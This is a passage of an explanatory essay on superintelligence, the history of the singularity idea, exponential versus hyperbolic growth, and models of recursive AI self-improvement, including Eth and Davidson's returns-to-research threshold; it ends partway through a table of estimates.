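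Adding members may also help less than expected. A reader who commented on *Superintelligence 5* claimed that the number of significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, while the number of scientists rose by about as much. He blamed bad organisation, which a group of AIs might avoid. Another reader, who had researched graphene, a one-atom-thick form of carbon, replied that scientists had used up the easy experiments and that each of his own was harder than the last. If so, good organisation alone would not prevent the decline. Both explanations fit the figures, so we can't tell from them how much a better-organised group would gain.

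### Does the equipment count?

Some critics think "superintelligence" is a misleading name for ordinary intelligence with powerful equipment. On this view, fast processors, large memories and perfect copying let a machine do more of the same thinking that people do, just as a crane does the same kind of lifting as a person but can lift more. A general model with a thousand tools would therefore be better equipped than people but no more intelligent.

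If equipment doesn't count toward a machine's abilities, it shouldn't count toward a person's either, and human performance then becomes far less impressive. An engineer without books, a calculator or a computer could not design an airliner, and if nobody had invented writing she would never have learned most of what she knows. It is also hard to say what a machine's equipment is. A library is clearly separate from its reader, but a model needs memory and a processor to run, just as a person needs a brain to think.

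The critics may be right that a superintelligence would not think in any fundamentally new way. They also argue that a machine's answer would not be superior if nobody could explain it to people, even with unlimited time. But an answer might be explainable in principle and still take longer than a lifetime to follow. Mathematicians could rely on a proof that long if software such as Lean could check it step by step. In any case, Bostrom's definition concerns only performance, so a machine could meet it even if all its advantages came from equipment.

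Genewein and colleagues let both sides use equipment. Their experts of 2010 have search engines and supercomputers, but not AlphaFold or large language models. A fixed date is needed to keep the standard from rising, but the choice of date affects the result. An ordinary office with a few computers would easily beat experts from 1910 at any large calculation.

A large research group using the AI tools of 2026 might outperform the experts of 2010 on many problems. Much of its success would be due to software, but the group would not be an artificial superintelligence, because people would still be doing part of the thinking. Measuring the AI's contribution would require testing how well the AI performed without people.

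### Does there have to be a single agent?

Bostrom and Drexler disagree about whether superintelligent performance is likely to come from a single agent, a system that pursues its own goals across many situations. Bostrom allows for collectives, but his best-known scenarios involve one powerful agent with one overriding goal. He also warns that a powerful enough search for solutions could produce agent-like behaviour in software designed as a passive tool, and suggests it may be better to build agents on purpose.

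Drexler thinks this picture treats intelligence too much like a human mind. A translation service could draw on a superhuman knowledge of history and psychology to translate one letter and then stop, since the job requires no long-term plans. He points out that Bostrom himself believes almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal. If so, a highly intelligent system could have a small goal that it reaches in seconds.

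Combining such services need not produce a single agent either. Drexler notes that there is no standard way to merge the preferences of several agents into one set, and a well-known example from voting theory shows why. Suppose three services rank three plans:

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design service | A | B | C |
| Safety service | B | C | A |
| Cost service | C | A | B |

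Two of the three services rank plan A above plan B, two rank B above C, and two rank C above A. Each service's ranking is consistent, but the majority ranking is circular, so the group cannot be described as one agent that always picks its highest-ranked plan. A user can also consult one service without the others, or have one check another's work for faults.

The example shows that a group of services need not act as a single agent, though it still could. If one service made all the final decisions, its ranking would become the whole network's. Drexler accepts that people could combine services into an agent, and that agent-like behaviour could emerge by accident from interactions between services. He also thinks somebody will probably build AGI agents unless others actively prevent it. Many customers would also rather hand over a whole project than approve every step, and a system that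 runs a whole project has to keep pursuing a goal when circumstances change.

Drexler therefore has a good argument that superintelligent performance does not require a single agent, but his argument that people will choose to do without one is weaker. Under the definition that Genewein and colleagues use, a network of services would count as superintelligent if it outperformed the experts of 2010 at virtually everything and took a tenth of the time, whether or not it had a goal of its own.

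## What does "singularity" mean beyond faster computers?

The word "singularity" usually describes technological change that reinforces itself until human life can no longer go on as before. Faster computers might help cause this, but for decades chips have become faster because people designed better ones, and hardly anyone calls that a singularity. People who use the word disagree about what has to speed up, whether it must become infinite, and whether superhuman minds are necessary.

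### An idea that began with a calculator

Hutter traces dreams of self-amplifying technology back to an early mechanical calculator, described in an 1847 article by R. Thornton in *The Expounder of Primitive Christianity*, a publication of the Universalist Church in Michigan (*Some Michigan vital records*, 2004). Thornton relays a report from a school journal's editor, who had come across the machine on a trip to Cincinnati. Its operator turned a crank to add, subtract, multiply and divide. The editor feared that such machines would do great harm in schools, because pupils could get answers without mental effort. Thornton wondered whether better versions might one day work out how to fix all their own defects and "then grind out ideas beyond the ken of mortal mind".

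He may have been joking, but his remark combines a machine that improves itself with a machine that outthinks people. Calculators have since become vastly faster, but they have done neither. A crank-operated calculator was a poor reason to expect such a machine soon. The idea could still be right, because people were designing flying machines centuries before anyone built one that worked.

The word "singularity" entered the discussion through the mathematician John von Neumann. In a 1958 tribute to the late von Neumann, his colleague Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation about how accelerating technological progress seemed to be approaching a singularity "beyond which human affairs, as we know them, could not continue". Vinge thinks von Neumann was still thinking of normal progress, not the creation of superhuman minds. Good introduced superhuman minds in 1965 with his machine that designs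 better machines, but he called the result an intelligence explosion. According to Genewein and colleagues, Ray Solomonoff, a founder of AI research, became the first to discuss hyperbolic growth in connection with self-improving AI in 1985.

In 1993, Vinge treated superhuman intelligence as the essence of the singularity. Without it, he wrote, people would get only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". He compared the change to the rise of humans among the animals. Animals mostly adapt no faster than natural selection, which works through trial and error in the real world. People can ask "what if?" in their heads, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge expected minds that could run such simulations much faster still to outpace people in the same way. He thought this superhuman intelligence might come from AI, computer networks, close links between people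 and computers, or biological improvements to the brain.

Vinge knew that enthusiasts had been predicting AI within thirty years for about three decades, so he gave specific dates. He said he would be surprised if the singularity came before 2005 or after 2030. Vinge (2010), in *The Technological Singularity*, kept the same range, which ends in about four years.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the idea to a much wider public, especially with his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. He proposes a "law of accelerating returns", under which many kinds of technology improve exponentially and people find a new technology whenever an old one approaches its limits. Walsh reports that Kurzweil expects the singularity in about 2045. Kurzweil supports his case with many graphs, and Hutter warns readers to watch how he selects the data. Selection is a particular problem with lists of historical milestones,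 because people know more about recent centuries than about the Stone Age. They will tend to list more recent events, so progress will seem to accelerate even if it didn't.

### Three claims under one name

In a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky complains that people lump several ideas together when they discuss the singularity. He separates three schools of thought, each with a core claim and a much bolder strong claim.

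| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology helps people make more technology, so change speeds up. | Progress follows smooth curves, so we can predict fairly precisely when AI will arrive. | Kurzweil |
| Event horizon | Minds better than ours will make the future far stranger than new gadgets could. | Nobody can predict anything about that future. | Vinge |
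| Intelligence explosion | Better minds can design still better minds. | Each improvement sets off more than one further improvement of similar size, and the process quickly leads to superintelligence. | Good |

The core claims support each other, but Yudkowsky points out that the strong claims conflict. Someone who extends today's trend in computing speed to 2099, and also says that AI will surpass people in 2045, is assuming that superhuman engineers will improve chips no faster than human ones did. That contradicts the strong claim about an intelligence explosion. The forecaster is also assuming that we can predict what those engineers will do, which contradicts the strong event-horizon claim.

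That denial goes too far, as Yudkowsky illustrates with Deep Blue. Nobody could predict its moves without playing chess as well as it did, but an ordinary player facing it could predict with great confidence that she would lose. People might likewise foresee some of what a superintelligence would achieve without foreseeing how. In notes for a talk, Vinge (2005) makes only the weaker claim that what lies beyond a singularity is less predictable than what came before. This is much easier to accept, but it makes the event horizon a matter of degree, since nobody in 1847 could have predicted the internet either.

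Accelerating change is the only one of the three that might require nothing more than better tools. The economist Robin Hanson, whom Hutter quotes, estimates that the world economy doubled every 250,000 years before farming, every 900 years once people farmed, and every 15 years after the Industrial Revolution. The doubling time shrank about 280-fold and then 60-fold. Another jump of similar size would bring it down to between three weeks and three months. Hanson suggests that superhuman machines might cause one, though two jumps are very little evidence for a third. Human minds were behind both earlier jumps, so a dramatic acceleration doesn't necessarily require superhuman intelligence.

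Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, tries to reunite the schools. He argues that all careful accounts of a singularity by the middle of this century combine acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence. Depending on the account, the quantity that accelerates may be intelligence, computing power per dollar or economic output. He uses "discontinuity" to mean a turning point in history that people cannot see past. He traces this sense of "singularity" to black holes, whose boundary, the event horizon, hides everything inside from outside observers. He doesn't think it comes from mathematics, though Vinge's notes give both mathematics and physics as models for the name.

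Eden's formula helps show what faster computers lack. Half a century of better chips has brought acceleration, at least in computing power, but neither discontinuity nor superintelligence. The formula fits some accounts less well. Von Neumann's singularity apparently did not involve superintelligence, and Eden allows a discontinuity to last for decades, which is longer than the word suggests. Vinge distinguishes a hard takeoff, which might take less than 100 hours and come without obvious warning, from a soft takeoff that lasts years. In a soft takeoff, people might not agree on when the singularity began or ended.

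### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

In mathematics, a quantity that becomes infinite in finite time has a singularity. Fast growth alone does not produce one, as a comparison of two kinds of growth shows. Let $A$ be some growing quantity, such as computing speed, which starts at 1 when the time $t$ is 0, and let $\frac{dA}{dt}$ be the rate at which it is rising. In exponential growth, the rate equals the quantity itself:

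$$\frac{dA}{dt} = A, \quad \text{so} \quad A = e^{t}$$

In hyperbolic growth, the rate equals the square of the quantity:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = A^2, \quad \text{so} \quad A = \frac{1}{1-t}$$

Exponential growth is like money in a savings account with a fixed interest rate. The balance rises by more dollars each year, but always by the same percentage. In hyperbolic growth, the interest rate rises in proportion to the balance, so an account ten times as large earns ten times the interest rate.

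| Time $t$ | Exponential growth | Hyperbolic growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2.5 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 2.7 | 100 |
| 1 | 2.7 | no finite value |
| 10 | about 22,000 | none |

The exponential curve eventually passes any given number, but its value is finite at every moment. The hyperbolic curve passes every number before $t$ reaches 1. It doubles from 1 to 2 in half a unit of time, from 2 to 4 in a quarter and from 4 to 8 in an eighth. Because each doubling takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many fit into one unit of time, whereas every exponential doubling takes about 0.69 units.

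At $t = 0.1$, the two curves differ by only about half a percent, so it would be hard to tell from early measurements, which always contain some error, whether a technology was growing exponentially or approaching a mathematical singularity.

Walsh points out that many people who predict a singularity claim only exponential growth. Vinge himself wrote of "an exponential runaway", and he said in later notes that nothing necessarily becomes infinite. Genewein and colleagues accept this looser use of the word, although they note that only hyperbolic growth leads to an actual singularity. As a recent example of very fast exponential growth, they describe how the effective computing power available for AI grows roughly tenfold a year. Each year, developers get about 1.5 times as much computing power per dollar, spend about 2.5 times as much on it, and need only about a third as much computing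 for the same result. If these trends lasted a decade, effective computing power would grow by a factor of 10 billion, which is still finite. Genewein and colleagues think the growth could become hyperbolic if AI systems sped up the research that produces their successors, but they expect frictions in any real system to slow it long before it became infinite.

Walsh also points out that whether intelligence grows exponentially depends on the scale, since exponential growth on one scale is a straight line on a logarithmic one. Hutter gives the example of a chess program that improves steadily on a scale from 0 to 1 until it reaches 1, which means perfect play. Replacing each rating $I$ with $\frac{1}{1-I}$ turns 0.9 into 10, 0.99 into 100, and perfect play into infinity. The new graph has a mathematical singularity even though the program has improved exactly as before.

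A prediction that machine intelligence will become infinite means little unless we know how the forecaster measures intelligence. Computing speed is easier to discuss because everyone can agree on what it means to double the number of operations per second. This may be why the best-known argument for a true mathematical singularity is about speed.

### Infinitely many doublings in four years

Hutter calls this the most compelling argument for expecting a singularity. He attributes the idea to Solomonoff, but quotes a short version from Yudkowsky's 1996 essay *Staring into the Singularity*.

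Suppose engineers double the speed of computers every two years. Then AIs that are as capable as the engineers take over the research, and they run on the computers that they improve. After two years they have doubled the speed of their own thinking. The next doubling also requires two years' worth of thought, but the AIs now get through that in one year. The one after that takes six months, the next takes three, and so on. The total time for all the doublings is

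$$2 + 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \dots = 4 \text{ years}$$

After ten doublings, the AIs think 1,024 times as fast as they did at the start, and about a day and a half of the four years remains. After twenty, they think about a million times as fast, and two minutes remain. An infinite number of doublings would fit into those two minutes, so the growth is hyperbolic, with a singularity at the end of the fourth year.

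Faster computers alone do not produce a singularity. Computers kept getting faster throughout the half-century before Hutter wrote, but the doublings did not come closer together. Engineers used each generation of computers to help design the next, but they thought no faster than their predecessors. The intervals between doublings start to halve only when the researchers themselves run on the hardware they are improving. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, would then imply its own breakdown, because progress would become far too fast for it. People usually expect it to break down because progress slows.

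The argument also depends on every part of a doubling speeding up along with the thinking. Suppose the two years consist of 21 months of research and three months of building the new machines, and the building always takes three months. The intervals would then be 24 months, 13.5, 8.25, about 5.6 and so on, never falling below three. Computing speed would end up growing about sixteenfold a year, which is extremely fast but still exponential. Even a small part of the work that doesn't speed up is therefore enough to remove the mathematical singularity, though the difference might not matter to people living through such a decade.

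Another assumption is that every doubling requires the same amount of thought. If each one required twice as much as the last, the AIs would think twice as fast about a problem that was twice as hard, and the interval would stay at two years forever. There is no reason in the argument to expect a shrinking interval rather than a constant one, or the reverse. Hutter also thinks the laws of physics would probably prevent infinite speed.

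Yudkowsky later wrote that the kind of singularity he worked on had little to do with Moore's law. By then, he was interested in AIs that redesigned their own minds rather than in the speed of their chips.

### A faster world with the same minds

Each step in the halving argument increases only speed. After twenty doublings, an AI researcher could do a million years of thinking in one year, but the argument doesn't imply that she could have an idea that was beyond her at the start. Hutter therefore calls this a speed explosion, a rapid increase in computing resources, and distinguishes it from an intelligence explosion, in which intelligence rises far beyond human level.

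He imagines a society of simulated people and asks what would happen if faster hardware sped up the whole simulation equally. A chess game that used to take an hour would still take an hour by the simulated clocks, and a bad player would still lose. The inhabitants could notice the change only if they could see the real world, where everyone would seem to slow down. If the speedup were hyperbolic, an endless simulated future would fit into a finite time outside, and the outside world would eventually appear to stop.

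People watching from outside could for a while record events in the simulation and play them back slowly, but they would fall further and further behind. Later they might be able to measure only broad statistical properties. Hutter adds that an advanced society would have good reasons to compress its information, and perfectly compressed information looks like random noise. The people outside might therefore see a very busy computer but not recognise any intelligence in it, let alone an intelligence explosion.

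The owners could also use the extra computing power to add inhabitants. The larger society would probably produce more inventions a year, and it might become more intelligent as a group, as an ant colony seems more intelligent than an ant. But its individual members would be no cleverer, and Hutter sees no clear sign that decisions get better when more people are involved.

Hutter's example is persuasive because the simulated society is sealed off. If its inhabitants did medical research for the people outside, those people might receive a century's worth of discoveries in a week. They would have good reason to call the society superhuman, even if the inhabitants thought their lives were ordinary. Such a society is in effect what Bostrom calls a speed superintelligence. Hutter accepts that the boundary between speed and intelligence is not sharp. With so much time to think, the inhabitants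 might also discover better ways of thinking, and the speed explosion would then lead to an intelligence explosion.

That result depends on the minds being sped up. A speed explosion, as defined, doesn't require minds, so it could happen to calculators if somebody else did the research and built the chips, but the calculators wouldn't make any discoveries with the extra speed.

### One without the other

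Superintelligence is a level of ability, while a singularity is a process or an event, so someone can expect one without the other, though how separate they are depends partly on definitions. Vinge includes superhuman intelligence in his definition of the singularity, so he could not consistently predict a singularity without it. Hutter defines a singularity as an infinite change in some observable quantity in finite time, so computing speed could have a singularity without anyone becoming more intelligent.

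Even on Vinge's definition, a superintelligence might arrive without a singularity. He predicted that it would create still more intelligent minds ever more quickly, but this does not follow from the word "superintelligence". Walsh, by contrast, expects machines with superhuman intelligence but no runaway growth, and says "We might just have to program much of this painfully ourselves." He thinks people confuse the ability to do a task with the ability to get better at it. In 2016 he pointed out that deep learning had made computers much better at recognising speech, but that people still had to come up with the improvements to deep learning. The example has aged, because general models can now write software, but the distinction is still a good one.

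Eden reports that the physicist Eric Chaisson compares galaxies, living things and aeroplanes by how fast energy flows through them relative to their mass. Chaisson finds that complexity has risen at an accelerating rate throughout the history of the universe. He expects superintelligence to be the next step but sees no reason to consider it more important than earlier ones. He therefore accepts acceleration and superintelligence but rejects the discontinuity that made the singularity special.

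Faster computers might bring neither superintelligence nor a singularity, a possibility Vinge described in 1993. Engineers would build very powerful hardware, but nothing would ever "wake up". Hardware progress would then level off, because the design work would become too complex for people and they would have failed to automate it. He thought people might remember the period as both a golden age and the end of progress.

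In his 2005 notes, Vinge suggested a half-joking law that would have this effect. He proposed that the usefulness of software might increase only with the logarithm of the hardware's power. A computer a million times as powerful as some early machine would then be only twice as useful as one a thousand times as powerful, because a million has six zeros and a thousand has three. Doubling the usefulness again would take a computer a trillion times as powerful as the early machine. Exponential progress in hardware would produce only slow, steady progress in what people could do with it.

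A machine can also improve itself and remain narrow. Hutter mentions programs that learn tic-tac-toe by playing against themselves. Without human advice, such a program might start with random moves, record which ones lead to wins, and choose those more often. Its opponent is a copy of itself, so the opponent also improves and exposes mistakes that a weaker one would have missed. After enough games, the program plays perfectly and every game against itself ends in a draw, so there is nothing left to improve.

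AlphaZero used the same basic idea in chess and Go, which are complex enough for self-play to produce superhuman skill. But it stayed narrow. It also did not become better at learning, because its developers wrote the rule by which it learned from its games, and that rule did not change over millions of games.

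## How could an AI improve itself, and when would the process speed up?

An AI could improve itself by designing better software or hardware for its successors, by producing better data for them to learn from, or by dividing up the research more efficiently. Progress would speed up only if each improvement increased the AI's research ability by more than the difficulty of making the next one increased. I. J. Good's 1965 argument leaves out this condition. Researchers have since expressed it as a single number, but they cannot yet estimate it precisely.

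### Good's argument, step by step

The passage from Good that Walsh quotes is only three sentences long. Written out as separate steps, it goes like this:

1. An ultraintelligent machine would far surpass any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

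The third step is reasonable. If people built the machine, and it is a far better designer than they are, it can probably build a better machine than they did, which means one better than itself.

The fourth step needs more support. An explosion would require each new machine to produce a better one, with improvements that stay large enough and come quickly enough to add up to something dramatic. Good says the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but gives no reason in this passage to expect improvements like that.

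He concludes that the first ultraintelligent machine is "the last invention that man need ever make." This conclusion doesn't depend on an explosion. If a machine were better than people at every kind of inventing, people could leave inventing to it even if its successors were only slightly better.

### Chalmers's version

The philosopher David Chalmers made the argument more explicit in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). He distinguishes three levels. "AI" is a machine at least as intelligent as a human, "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

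1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. Therefore, there will be AI++ before too long.

Chalmers adds "absent defeaters" to every line of his argument because a war could interrupt the process or people could decide to stop it. He also allows more time than many writers on the subject, since "before long" can mean centuries and "soon after" can mean decades.

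He argues that AI would lead to AI+ because whatever method produces a human-level machine can probably be extended to produce a more intelligent one. His argument for the step from AI+ to AI++, which Yampolskiy summarises, is by induction. If a system can produce a successor slightly more capable than itself, and the same is true of every later system, then after enough generations the result is a superintelligence.

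The induction relies on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, the claim that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the ability to design the next generation. If every generation is 10% more capable than the one before, the fiftieth is about 117 times as capable as the original. If the gains instead halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, every generation is still better than the one before, but none is ever more than about 21% better than the original, however many there are.

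### Does skill at tasks include skill at making better minds?

Walsh questions this link between intelligence and design by distinguishing between doing a task and getting better at it, which he calls the "meta-intelligence" argument. He adds that a learning algorithm often reaches a point on a particular task where no amount of tuning improves it further.

Walsh also suggests that electronic brains, like people, might find it hard to get better at learning in general. We find it much easier to get better at a particular task. Without the adjustment that keeps the average at 100, IQ scores have risen over the past century, but only slowly. Walsh writes that raising one's own IQ is about as slow and painful as it was a hundred years ago.

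In the sentence Walsh attacks, Chalmers predicts that "we", meaning people, will soon be able to improve the learning algorithm behind a human-level AI. This is an odd target, because the prediction could be true even if no machine ever improved itself. Walsh's objection is stronger against the step from AI+ to AI++, where the machines have to do the designing.

The comparison with people is also weaker than it looks, because people cannot edit their brains, make a spare copy, test the change overnight and delete the copy if it fails. Yampolskiy had made a similar comparison in an earlier paper, pointing out that programmers have access to their own source code, in the form of DNA, and still don't understand how it produces their intelligence. Genewein and colleagues note that AI systems have quick and detailed access to their own designs, and they think design changes could therefore matter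 much more for AI than genetic changes have mattered for humans since our species appeared. Access doesn't guarantee understanding, since a trained network consists of a huge set of numbers that nobody chose individually. But the code that trains it is ordinary software, which a good programmer can read and change.

Yampolskiy replies to Walsh that a superintelligence by definition outperforms people in all domains, including AI research, so it will build something more intelligent if that is possible. He still calls Walsh's objection probably the strongest one against an intelligence explosion, because nobody knows whether such improvement is possible.

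Bostrom's definition of superintelligence doesn't fully support Yampolskiy's argument. The phrase "virtually all domains" would allow a superintelligence to have a few gaps, and AI research could be one of them, though that would be a strange coincidence. More importantly, a machine that is better than people at AI research is guaranteed only to make faster progress than they would. If people would make almost no progress, the machine might not make much either.

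Walsh was probably right about the speech-recognition programs he had in mind, which couldn't do any part of AI research. His objection applies differently to a general model, which can read papers, write training code, run experiments and look for mistakes in the results. For such a model, improving a learning algorithm is itself a task, or a collection of tasks. We need evidence to tell whether it can do all of them well enough, because a distinction between two kinds of ability can't settle that in advance.

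Walsh also objects to the idea that human-level intelligence is a tipping point. He asks whether this means the level of an average person or of the smartest person who ever lived, and sees no reason to think either is special. Yampolskiy agrees that nobody knows the minimum level needed, but guesses that it is around the human level and allows that it could be lower. There may be no single threshold. One machine as good as one researcher would hardly change a field with many thousands of researchers, but a million copies might change it completely.

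### Three things that people call self-improvement

The simplest case of self-improvement is an optimising compiler, a program that makes code faster without changing what the code does. A compiler is itself a program, so it can process its own source code, and the resulting copy may run 20% faster. But the faster copy still optimises code in the same way, so when it processes the source code again, it produces a duplicate of itself and the improvement stops after one round.

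An AI can keep learning within a fixed design for much longer, as AlphaZero did when it taught itself chess using a learning rule that never changed.

A system can improve itself by changing the method it uses to find improvements. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a theoretical example in 2003, the "Gödel machine", which Genewein and colleagues mention. It can rewrite any part of its own program, including the part that searches for rewrites, once it has proved that the change will help. If it finds a better way to search, it uses that method to look for the next change.

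Yampolskiy's own classification, from a 2015 paper called *Analysis of Types of Self-Improving Software*, draws the lines slightly differently:

- Self-modification changes a program's code without improving it. A computer virus may do this to hide from security software.
- Weak self-improvement tunes or adapts a program but leaves its underlying algorithm in place. The compiler and AlphaZero both seem to belong here.
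- Strong, or recursive, self-improvement can replace the algorithm with a completely different one, and do so repeatedly, with each version better than the last at producing the next.

Under this classification, adding hardware isn't recursive self-improvement. Yampolskiy's example is a system that buys more memory. It will probably perform better, but it won't get better at improving itself. To count as recursively self-improving, it would have to invent a faster type of memory.

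Only redesign fits the idea of a singularity, because only redesign makes a system better at improving itself. The compiler stops improving after one round, and AlphaZero's fixed learning rule limits how fast it can learn. A pocket calculator can do none of these things, because its program is fixed and it never learns. It also cannot represent a design for a calculator, let alone compare two designs and choose the better one.

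### Genes, culture and the division of labour

Genewein and colleagues describe three routes by which AI could improve AI, and compare each with something that made humans more capable.

They call better code and designs the "genetic" route. The designs include network architectures, training methods, chips and chip manufacturing processes. One example is AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model proposes changes to programs and automatic tests select the best ones. It has found improved circuits for production chips and faster ways to multiply matrices, which are grids of numbers. Multiplying two four-by-four matrices by the schoolbook method takes 64 separate multiplications. A method from 1969 reduced this to 49, and in 2025 AlphaEvolve found one that takes 48. Unlike a calculator, which carries out a method somebody else devised, AlphaEvolve searches for a better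 one.

Training a language model is largely matrix multiplication, so this kind of discovery can help build the next model. Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that AlphaEvolve had cut the training time of Gemini models by 1%. AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, so this is a feedback loop, though a very weak one.

The "memetic", or cultural, route works through data and knowledge. Human genes have changed little in the last few thousand years, but people have accumulated books, tools and proofs that save each generation from starting again. Similarly, an AI system can use a lot of computing to produce something good, and its successor can learn from the result. AlphaZero did this throughout its training. Its network suggested promising moves, a search examined them and usually found something better, and the network then learned to suggest the better move straight away, so the next search began from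 better suggestions.

A language model could do the same with mathematics. Suppose it proves 5% of a set of theorems on the first attempt and 40% within a hundred attempts at each, with proof-checking software identifying the correct proofs. Its developers can train the next model on those proofs, and that model might prove 15% on the first attempt. The checking is essential. Genewein and colleagues cite evidence that models trained on their own unfiltered output stop improving and can even get worse.

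Genewein and colleagues count AlphaZero's improvement as recursive, but by Yampolskiy's standard it was not, because AlphaZero's design never changed. The disagreement is mostly about the word "recursive". Genewein and colleagues call some data "privileged" because it concerns the design of AI systems. Data from a million chess games makes a better chess player, while a paper that describes a better training method can make a better learner, and the cultural route then feeds into the genetic one.

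The "cooperative" route is division of labour. Einstein could not have worked out general relativity if he had needed to hunt or farm for his food, even with every relevant book in front of him. Suppose a company runs 100 identical AI research agents, then replaces those that check code with specialists that need less computing. If this saves a fifth of the computing, the company can run 125 agents on the same machines. A team of that size may have enough work for another specialist, which saves more computing and makes room for more agents. The process is recursive because the group uses the computing it saves to grow. Since today's agents specialise so little, Genewein and colleagues leave open whether this route will ever be important.

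### A loop that slows and a loop that speeds up

A feedback loop does not have to accelerate. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives the example of computer chips, which power the tools that engineers use to design better chips. In the AI research loop that the paper describes, better AI systems amount to a larger research workforce, which produces still better systems.

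The first part can work without any new hardware. If software improves so that each AI researcher needs half as much computing, a company can run twice as many on the machines it already has. There could be many AI researchers from the start, because training a model takes far more computing than running it. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) estimates that the computers needed to train a leading model could afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies of it.

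A deliberately simple model illustrates when the process would speed up. A single AI researcher writes one paper a month, and it takes two papers to double the efficiency of the software. After two months, the same hardware can run two researchers, then four after the next doubling, and so on. Easy discoveries come first, so each doubling takes more papers than the one before, and whether the process speeds up depends on how many more.

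| | Papers needed for each doubling | Researchers at work | Months taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress slows | 2, 6, 18 | 1, 2, 4 | 2, 3, 4.5 |
| Progress is steady | 2, 4, 8 | 1, 2, 4 | 2, 2, 2 |
| Progress speeds up | 2, 3, 4.5 | 1, 2, 4 | 2, 1.5, 1.1 |

Research gets harder in all three rows, while the workforce grows at the same rate in each. When the number of papers needed triples with each doubling, the work grows faster than the workforce, so each doubling takes longer than the last. When the number rises by only half, the workforce grows faster, and each doubling takes three-quarters as long as the last. An endless series of such doublings would fit into eight months, which is the hyperbolic pattern that leads to a mathematical singularity.

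### Why the threshold is 1

Eth and Davidson use one number, the returns to research ($r$), to compare growth in the research workforce with growth in the work needed for further progress. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time the total amount of research ever done doubles. They also count improvements that make AI more capable. Such an improvement counts as one doubling if it adds as much to the AI's total intellectual output as doubling its efficiency would.

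The threshold follows in three steps.

1. Each doubling of total research gives $r$ doublings of software. To double software once, total research must therefore grow by a factor of $2^{1/r}$.
2. The next doubling starts from a total that is already $2^{1/r}$ times as large and has to multiply it by the same factor again. It therefore takes $2^{1/r}$ times as much new work as the previous doubling.
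3. If AI does all the research, doubling the software also doubles the workforce. The time for each doubling is therefore the previous time multiplied by

$$\frac{2^{1/r}}{2} = 2^{\frac{1}{r}-1}$$

When $r$ is 1, the exponent is zero and the factor is 1, so every doubling takes equally long and growth is exponential. When $r$ is above 1, the factor is below 1 and progress speeds up. When $r$ is below 1, progress slows. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the next few go as follows:

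| $r$ | New work, compared with the previous doubling | Months for successive doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 times | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 |
| 1 | 2 times | 12, 12, 12, 12 |
| 0.5 | 4 times | 12, 24, 48, 96 |

When $r$ is 2, the model reaches infinity after about 41 months. When $r$ is 0.5, the first three doublings take seven years and the fourth takes another eight.

The times for doubling total research are different from these. If the first doubling took 12 months, the next two would take 6 and 3 months with $r$ at 2, and about 17 and 24 months with $r$ at 0.5. The threshold for $r$ is the same for both kinds of doubling.

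The philosopher Toby Ord notes that researchers usually write such models as differential equations, which link the speed of improvement to the current level of ability. With suitable units, and with $A$ for software efficiency, this one becomes

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = r\,A^{\,2-\frac{1}{r}}$$

The exponent is 1 when $r$ is 1, which is the equation for exponential growth, and greater than 1 whenever $r$ is.

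AI that could do all the research would suddenly enlarge the workforce, which would speed up progress even if $r$ were below 1. Eth and Davidson put the current doubling time of software efficiency at about six months and guess that it might fall to one or two. If it fell to one month and $r$ were 0.7, the next five doublings would take about 30, 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software would improve roughly thirtyfold in under a year, even though each doubling took longer than the last. If $r$ were 3, the same five doublings would take about 30, 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. Ord also allows that self-improvement could matter a great deal without being explosive.

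Exactly exponential growth looks like the least likely outcome, since $r$ would have to be exactly 1. Eth and Davidson suggest it could still happen if people put up barriers when progress seemed alarmingly fast and removed them when it seemed slow, much as governments tightened and relaxed their rules during the COVID pandemic.

### What the model assumes

The derivation assumes that AI systems do all the research. If people still do an essential part of it, doubling the software does not double the workforce. The derivation also assumes that twice as many researchers do twice as much useful work, but in practice they may duplicate work or have to wait for each other's results.

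In the model, hardware stays fixed, and researchers always have enough computing power for their experiments and never wait months for a new AI to train. Hardware limits, computing shortages or long training runs could each slow or stop the loop. Fixed hardware also makes the model's estimate conservative in one respect, because companies would presumably keep buying and improving chips.

Finally, $r$ has to stay roughly constant. Eth and Davidson defend this mainly by analogy with solar panels and transistors, whose cost has fallen by a steady percentage with each doubling of cumulative production, sometimes for decades. They admit that the evidence is indirect and that this assumption is one of the more likely to be wrong in a way that overturns their conclusion. They also expect $r$ to fall eventually, as software approaches its physical limits.

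### Estimating r from the past

We can estimate $r$ from decades of AI research by people, even though the self-improvement loop doesn't exist yet, because $r$ describes how research turns into better software, whoever does it. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* explains the usual method, which is to compare how fast algorithms have improved with how fast the research behind them has grown. If software efficiency doubled six times while total research doubled four times, $r$ would be 6 ÷ 4, or 1.5.

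Eth and Davidson take most of their figures from Epoch AI. Epoch AI measured progress by how much less computing or data a program needed to reach a given level of performance, and it measured the amount of research by the number of researchers in a field.

| Field | Central estimate of $r$ |
|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.4 |
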